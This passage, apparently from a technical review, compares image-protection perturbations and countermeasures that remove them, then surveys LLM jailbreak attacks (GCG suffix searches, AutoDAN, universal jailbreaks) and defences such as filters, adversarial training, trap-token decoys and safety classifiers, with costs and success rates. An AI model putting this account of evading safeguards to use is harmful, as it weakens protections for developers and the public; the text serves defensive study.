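| PhotoGuard, full process | 0.552 | 0.428 | 212 s | 30.8 GB |
| FastProtect | 0.451 | 0.360 | 0.04 s | 0.8 GB |
| Universal "tiger" pattern | 0.606 | 0.355 | Almost none | None |

The universal pattern changed the edits most and was the least visible, although PhotoGuard had a larger perturbation budget (16/255 instead of 10/255). The slow version of PhotoGuard changed the edits no more than the fast one. It did slightly better than both the fast version and the universal pattern on a second measure, the similarity in content between the edited picture and the original.

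The universal pattern also had a new objective, so this result does not show that sharing a perturbation does not weaken protection. When Lee and colleagues made a universal pattern with PhotoGuard's encoder objective, the edits changed by only 0.452, compared with 0.584 for separate perturbations. A smaller budget may explain part of that drop. The universal pattern can also fail when a picture resembles its target, such as a bear when the target is a tiger, or when someone asks the model to replace a very large or very small part of a picture.

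### A generator for each new picture

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, tested universality while keeping the objective fixed. Their tool, PDM, is a small diffusion model that generates a new perturbation for each image in 50 denoising steps. They first trained it to imitate perturbations from PGD searches with varied step sizes and numbers of steps, so that it had a range of solutions to learn from. They then trained it further on how well its own perturbations worked.

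The objective exploits the way fine-tuning works. For a picture, let $r$ be the difference between the noise the model predicts and the noise actually added. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce $\|r\|^2$. PDM instead increases the part of the protected picture's error $r_p$ that points in a fixed direction $r_t$, which comes from a target image:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\langle r_p,r_t\rangle}{\|r_t\|_2}$$

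All the protected pictures then push the model towards the same mistake, which it reproduces in its output. Trying to make $r_p$ match $r_t$ exactly works much less well. The squared distance between them contains $\|r_p\|^2$, so minimising this distance also reduces the error that fine-tuning is meant to reduce. In one test with a budget of 4/255, exact matching left the model slightly better at imitating faces than unprotected pictures did.

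The next table gives results for 20 people and 20 artists on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The face score is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by the similarity of those faces to the real person. The style score compares generated pictures with the artist's own. Visibility is the LPIPS value for the face pictures.

| Method | Time per picture | Memory | Visibility (lower is better) | Face score (lower is better) | Style score (lower is better) |
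|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | – | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 s | 4.9 GB | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.254 |
| Mist | 11.3 s | 5.1 GB | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.263 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 s | 14.6 GB | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 s | 16.5 GB | 0.240 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| RID (one-step generator) | 0.3 s | 2.1 GB | 0.219 | 0.362 | 0.374 |
| PDM | 1.0 s | 2.8 GB | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.156 |
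| PDM, reduced strength | 1.0 s | 2.8 GB | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.207 |

MetaCloak, the slowest tool, took almost 28 minutes per picture and protected less well than PhotoGuard, so more computation did not reliably improve protection. PDM's perturbations were the most visible at full strength, but those of its weaker version were less visible than every other tool's in the table and still protected better. RID's style score is a poor test of the method, because its developers had trained RID only on faces.

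The times for Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak include preparation for each person or artist, which the owner can spread over all the pictures of that subject. If $N_{\text{id}}$ is the number of subjects and $N_{\text{img}}$ the number of pictures, the total cost is

$$c_{\text{id}}N_{\text{id}}+c_{\text{img}}N_{\text{img}}$$

PDM needs no preparation for each subject, so its only recurring computation is about one second per picture. Its developers have already trained it, and the training does not need to be repeated.

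A universal pattern trained with PDM's objective and data did far worse than PDM on art. In a test with ten artists, the style score was 0.414 without protection, 0.356 with the universal pattern, 0.228 with a one-step generator and 0.145 with PDM, so the universal pattern achieved about a fifth of PDM's reduction. It did better on faces, where its score works out to roughly 0.19, compared with 0.406 without protection, 0.172 for PhotoGuard and 0.070 for PDM. A strong objective can therefore bring a universal pattern close to PhotoGuard, an older tool that searches separately for each picture, but adapting to the picture still adds a great deal of protection.

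### Whether protection lasts

Pictures online rarely stay exactly as uploaded, and an imitator can also process them deliberately. Two months after the PhotoGuard paper, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that ordinary compression could undo PhotoGuard's encoder method. *DCT-Shield* points out that a larger budget makes a perturbation more resistant to compression but also makes the picture visibly noisier.

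Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth more broadly in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them, either directly or with one of four countermeasures. Most of the countermeasures only processed the pictures with widely available tools before fine-tuning.

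For each of ten prompts, five people compared the picture made using a countermeasure with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. A countermeasure's success rate was the share of comparisons in which people preferred its picture. A rate of 50% would mean the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero would mean it worked very well.

The most effective countermeasure had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well for historical and contemporary artists, at 42.2% and 43.5%. Choosing the best of the four results for each prompt raised the rate to at least 50%, but this comparison favours the imitator because the model trained on unprotected work produces only one result per prompt. The success rate also varied widely between artists, and artists cannot check in advance how well a tool will protect their work.

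Glaze 1.1.1 lost much of its effect even without a countermeasure. People preferred the imitation from protected pictures in 30% of comparisons, whereas the original Glaze evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software, which an artist cannot control. The judges were online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. The results therefore reflect what potential customers would accept as an imitation, and trained artists might be stricter.

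In a reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the strongest countermeasure significantly weakened Glaze 1 and had some effect on Glaze 2.0. They argued that the countermeasure damages the picture, especially faces and textured art, which removes part of the style the imitator wants to copy. They later acknowledged that the original researchers' code produced better pictures than their own reconstruction of the method. Glaze 2.1, released in response, offers more resistance, though the effect still varies with the artist and style.

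The two groups disagree more fundamentally about whether imperfect protection is worthwhile. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak tool will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The value of imperfect protection depends largely on how many imitators use countermeasures, which the experiment did not measure. Protection that stops only imitators who don't use them may still be worthwhile if artists know its limits, but the 30% result suggests that Glaze 1.1.1 did not reliably stop even these imitators.

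Newer tools resist light processing better. Park, Kang and Ahn trained PDM on pictures they had randomly compressed, resized or made noisy. The table gives face scores for ten people after an imitator processes the pictures. Lower scores again mean better protection.

| Processing | No protection | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
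| Shrinking by half | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.176 |
| Regeneration by an image model | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |

Compression alone removed almost all of PhotoGuard's protection but left most of PDM's. After regeneration, none of the tools had a measurable effect. The universal pattern by Lee and colleagues also became less effective. It lowered the similarity between the edited picture and the original by 0.071 without processing, 0.046 after compression and 0.021 after regeneration. The processing itself may account for part of the last two reductions.

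Regeneration requires no specialised software. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose image models against six protection schemes in eight case studies, in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*. These models removed the perturbations more effectively than earlier purpose-built tools. As general image models improve, published pictures may therefore become easier to imitate even if nobody works on defeating protection.

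### The owner has to act first

Hönig and colleagues argue that these weaknesses are inherent because the owner can't change a protected picture once someone has downloaded it. The imitator can wait for a better countermeasure or a new model and needs to succeed only once. The Glaze team expects artists to update the tool and treat their pictures again, but older copies may survive in web archives. By contrast, someone attacking a chatbot can run a new search whenever a model update disables an old perturbation.

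To test whether protection carries over to other models, Park, Kang and Ahn made perturbations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned other models on the protected pictures. On version 2.1, PDM still reduced the face score by 83%, about as much as on the original model. On Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model with a different encoder and denoising network, the reduction was 30%, and the five older tools in the test gave no protection. Most of the strongest editing models are closed, as *MIRAGE* notes, so image owners cannot compute gradients through them and have little chance to prepare for them.

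Sharing a perturbation across thousands of pictures adds another risk, because anyone who works out the pattern from some of them can subtract it from all the others. Lee and colleagues respond that their method can produce many different patterns, even for the same target. They show that patterns with different targets protect about equally well, but this result does not show how hard it is to recover any one pattern.

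Giving each owner a private pattern would limit the damage but bring back some of the computation that a shared pattern saves. Lee and colleagues trained their pattern for 20 passes over 10,000 pictures, about as many steps as 2,000 separate searches of 100 steps each. A pattern made from only ten pictures changed the edits less, scoring 0.517 instead of 0.606. If it also took 20 passes, it would need no more steps than protecting two pictures separately, so a private pattern might be practical for an owner who accepts weaker protection.

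Computing a separate perturbation for each picture does not remove the risk, because perturbations from the same tool can share recognisable traits. The Glaze team argues that its changes are hard to undo partly because they differ from one artwork to the next. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system to recognise and remove the perturbations of several tools, using examples made with the public software. It detected 99.98% of pictures protected by NightShade, a Glaze team tool that tries to corrupt a model's training, with no false alarms on unprotected pictures. The researchers report that the system also works against Glaze, but these detection rates are for NightShade only.

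According to the LightShed project, people had downloaded Glaze and NightShade more than 8.8 million times by 2025, so a single removal system could affect a great many pictures. The LightShed researchers share their code only on request and for research. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk and the group wants to help develop better tools.

Some researchers now build the protection into the model instead. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes two such methods, GuardDoor and APDM. GuardDoor retrains a model's encoder and decoder so that specially marked pictures turn into a fixed pattern, while APDM changes a model so that users cannot personalise it to particular people. A developer can update this kind of protection after the pictures are online, which a picture's owner cannot do alone. But it works only in models whose developers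 adopt it, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove the protection by retraining the model.

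## Defences and tests of deployed systems

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change its defences after an attack appears, which the owner of a published picture cannot do. If many people send the same suffix, the company has many chances to notice it, and can then block it, look for similar suffixes or train the model to refuse. Suffixes made for single prompts differ each time, but an attacker who searches for them on the company's own model has to send a great many queries, which the company can also notice.

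### What the defender gets to see

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Blocking a suffix made for one request stops the attack only for that request, whereas fixing a universal suffix stops it for every request it would have worked on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company prioritizes broadly reusable attacks and retests the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

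Blocking an exact string gives limited protection. Liao and Sun's universal search produced 257 suffixes, so a company that blocked only the best one would leave the other 256 unblocked. To benefit much from a recorded attack, the company has to train a filter or the model to recognise what such suffixes have in common.

The trail of queries is also less reliable than it sounds, because whether the defender sees one depends on where the search runs, and much less on how many prompts the result is meant for. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts a full GCG search at 256,000 queries, which would be conspicuous coming from one account. But GCG needs gradients, so the attacker runs it on a surrogate model and the company sees only the finished prompt. A universal search on the victim model does leave a trail. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's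 AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but needed 660,000 to 800,000 queries for each. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it recommends that companies monitor patterns across many queries.

### Filters and input processing

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve existing defences on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, using five suffix attacks and 100 harmful requests. The table gives success rates for some of the defences and attacks, averaged over the three models. GCG produces unreadable strings, AutoDAN produces readable text, and JSAA combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search.

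| Defence | Method | GCG | AutoDAN | JSAA | All five attacks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | 46% | 85% | 53% | – |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 5% | 46% | 85% | 36% | 0.09 s |
| SmoothLLM | Runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt | 4% | 38% | 51% | 23% | 38.8 s |
| Gradient Cuff | Measures how small changes affect the model's tendency to refuse | 2% | 9% | 31% | 10% | 34.4 s |
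| LlamaGuard | A separate model classifies the prompt | 12% | 31% | 40% | 26% | 0.38 s |
| WildGuard | A separate model classifies the prompt | 0% | 2% | 0% | Below 1% | 2.3 s |

The perplexity filter stopped most GCG suffixes without prior examples of them, because they are all improbable strings. A suffix made for a single prompt is therefore not necessarily harder to detect than one shared across prompts. The filter had no effect on AutoDAN or JSAA, whose prompts are mostly ordinary language.

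None of these attacks took the defence into account, so the low rates for GCG probably make it look stronger than it is. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted a random search to filters of this type, it still succeeded on most requests. WildGuard's results need the same caution because, although it can recognise a harmful request whatever suffix follows, it is itself a model that an attacker can target. The search algorithms in *Claudini* targeted a similar open model.

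SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a few characters in each. This usually breaks a computed suffix but leaves the request legible, so the model refuses most of the copies and SmoothLLM follows the majority. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the defence takes between 2 and 12 queries per prompt, compared with 256,000 for the attacker's search. But the attacker searches only once per suffix, while the defender runs the extra queries on every message, including harmless ones. At ten extra queries per message, the defender has used as many queries as the attacker after 25,600 messages, which a popular chatbot receives very quickly. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid these repeated runs by damping the suffix's influence on attention.

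### Training against attacks

Filters leave the model itself unchanged. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2017, instead changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the right output even on the worst permitted perturbation of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\Delta}\ \ell_\theta(x_i\oplus\delta_i,\;z_i)$$

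Here $z_i$ is the output the developer wants, such as a refusal, and $\ell_\theta$ is the model's error on it. For each batch of examples, the developer runs $k$ steps of an attack to find perturbations that raise the error, then updates the weights to lower the error on the perturbed examples. Old perturbations become less useful as training proceeds, because the updated model may already resist them.

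An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does each attack step. Adversarial training with $k$ attack steps per update therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much compute as ordinary training, or eight times as much for seven steps. Skipping the weight gradients during the attack, as in the earlier estimate for images, lowers the factor to about $1+2k/3$, or 5.7 for seven steps. Like an attacker with many prompts, the defender has to run a separate search for every example, and every change to the model puts earlier searches out of date.

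The factor is far larger for text. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOPs for one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B and $3.2\times10^{12}$ for processing the prompt once. An ordinary training update on that prompt would take three times as much computation as processing it once, so a GCG step uses as much computation as about 34 updates. Even five steps per example would multiply the computation needed for training by about 170, and a full 500-step search would multiply it by 17,000.

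One way to reduce this factor is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors inside the model instead of the tokens. As with pixels, the developer can then follow the gradient directly, so the factor falls back to about $k+1$, or 11 instead of roughly 340 for ten steps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports strong robustness for this method and for R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, but notes that both update the full model and use a lot of compute to generate attacks.

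The paper's own method trains only a small add-on and computes the attacks on a stand-in that needs less compute than the model itself. On Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the success rate of a random-suffix attack from 98% to 38%. It did better against GCG. The researchers suggest that random suffixes exploit weaknesses that the training perturbations did not reach. In these tests, the model labelled texts as positive or negative, a task that is easier to score than refusal and may respond differently to training.

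Sharing one perturbation across a batch would save even more computation. The backward pass that gives the weight gradients can also give the gradient for each input. A developer could average the input gradients, improve the shared perturbation by one step and update the weights in the same pass, with little more computation than ordinary training. However, the model would be trained only against universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a classifier on universal patterns, newly computed ones still worked on most images. This suggests that low-compute training can fail to stop even the kind of attack it uses, though classifiers from 2016 are weak evidence about current language models.

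OpenAI spreads the work differently, by training an automated attacker, the defender's version of a learned generator, and using its prompts as training data. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with about 18 against the predecessor. Real attempts differ in difficulty, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer.

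OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. According to the system card, the tests used fixed sets of prompts that had been aimed at earlier models, which favours the newer one. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra's high refusal rates can't be due only to familiarity with one attacker's style. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models, so the added robustness did not come from refusing more requests of every kind.

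Researchers have also tested whether a new search can break a model after adversarial training. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested defences on the very simple task of stopping a model from writing the word "purple". GCG still found working suffixes after adversarial training, though it needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a hand-written starting point. A search took an average of 12 hours on one A100. Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend that safety training aim to increase the time and computation attacks require in this way, but 12 hours on one GPU deters only attackers who need many suffixes.

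### Misleading the search

Snare, the defence that Du and colleagues propose, tries to waste the attacker's computation. They chose 100 rare "trap" tokens and fine-tuned a small add-on so that suffix searches would drift towards them. Training compares a random suffix $s$ with a copy $s'$ in which a trap token replaces one of the tokens. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the attacker's loss, two of the training terms together aim for

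$$\eta\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(s')\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(s)-\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin and $\eta$ a floor. The right-hand inequality makes the trap look like progress, and the left-hand one keeps the loss too high for a reliable jailbreak. A third term makes the gradient rank a trap token ahead of all other replacements. A fourth makes the model answer trapped prompts with something harmless that isn't a refusal. AutoDAN counts any such answer as success and stops, and on the three defended models between 96% and 100% of its attempts ended in a false success.

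With the add-on, the share of successful jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts fell from 53% to 8.3%, or 124 jailbreaks. Of these, 109 contained enough trap tokens for the defender to recognise them, so 15, or 1% of all attempts, both worked and escaped detection. Du and colleagues use the 1% figure to compare the add-on with other defences, so the comparison assumes that the defender checks each prompt for trap tokens and blocks those it recognises. This check takes a fraction of a millisecond, and the add-on needs 16 megabytes of memory.

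The 87.9% tracing rate depends heavily on one attack, which accounted for 91 of the successful jailbreaks, all of them traced. For the other four attacks combined, the defender could trace 18 of 33. The traps may also explain less of the protection than the design suggests. On Qwen2.5-7B, only 20% of the suffixes that GCG produced contained a trap token, yet none of the suffixes worked, so most searches failed without ending in a trap. Ordinary training to refuse the same requests left AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen at about 61%, whereas Snare reduced it to zero.

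Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Some banned the trap tokens from the search, some penalised them, and some ran up to 4,000 steps, but none succeeded. However, all these tests used GCG on Qwen. Without any defence, GCG had worked on only 28% of requests there, while JSAA had worked on 94%, so an adapted version of JSAA would have been a harder test. Apart from avoiding the trap tokens, the attackers also didn't change the loss that Snare is designed to distort.

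Snare lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.7 percentage points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 4.2 for Vicuna. The trap check wrongly flagged 0.23% of harmless texts for Llama and Qwen and about 5% for Vicuna. Snare also reduced the success of attacks that do not search for suffixes, although it cannot trace them. The success rate of hand-written jailbreaks, for example, fell from 38% to 4%.

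### Bounties and expert hours

Developers and government testers call a method a "universal jailbreak" if it gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. People usually write these methods by hand, and they may be ways of phrasing requests rather than fixed strings.

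OpenAI offers larger bounties for jailbreaks that work across many questions, which shows that it worries more about reusable attacks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to answer ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to answer them with several prompts. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an independent contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies.

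Anthropic has published the most detailed results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check exchanges for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. The UK AI Security Institute counts one fully successful attack by a person in another round of more than 3,700 hours.

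Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four later versions with eight questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, a full universal jailbreak is an attack that did this for all eight.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Full universal jailbreaks | Classifier computation (last generation = 100) |
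|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Classifier that reads replies in context | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The four full jailbreaks of the last generation took an average of 27 hours each, and the one against the next system took 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

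The production system's lead is uncertain. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and about 12% of such tests would turn up one or none by chance. Participants also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, far less than on the 2025 version, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

The fall in computation is clearer, and simple arithmetic explains most of it. If a cheap check costs $c_1$ per exchange and passes a share $f$ on to an expensive one costing $c_2$, the average cost is

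$$c_1+f\,c_2$$

In the system with two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second ($c_2$) and passed on 10% of exchanges, for a total of about $0.43\,c_2$. The production system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to values the chatbot has already computed. The probe uses negligible compute and passed on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about $0.055\,c_2$. This is an eightfold reduction, as Cunningham and colleagues also found. Unlike SmoothLLM, such a system does heavy computation only on suspicious messages. The production system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version.

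A jailbreak that gets past such classifiers can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on the last generation of classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Success rates based only on whether the model answered do not measure this loss.

These results provide little evidence about the suffixes and images that GCG and PGD produce. The hours measure how hard it is for people to invent a method, which depends on their skill and motivation, and nobody reports how many of the queries contained computed perturbations. Testers also knew the eight questions in advance, so success on all of them is like success on training inputs in the laboratory, and is only weak evidence that a method is universal. The tests do show that outsiders without access to the weights rarely get past the best classifiers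 by hand. The institute's automated attack, which also worked on new questions, is better evidence about computed perturbations, and it shows that the limit on queries is an important part of the protection.

Other systems are much easier to break. Testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). An expert took 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. Davies puts the time at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and the institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into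 safeguards.

The cost of jailbreaking newer models also varies widely. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost only $24. A $14,000 jailbreak that kept working for 1,000 questions would cost $14 per question, so quick detection can raise the cost per answer even without making the jailbreak harder to find. Comparisons like this remain rare, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare.

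Quick detection doesn't help with open models. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers cannot patch weights that other people already hold, so a universal suffix keeps working on every copy. Users can also switch off any separate classifier and easily remove the model's trained refusals, so an attacker who only wants answers from that model has little reason to search for a suffix.
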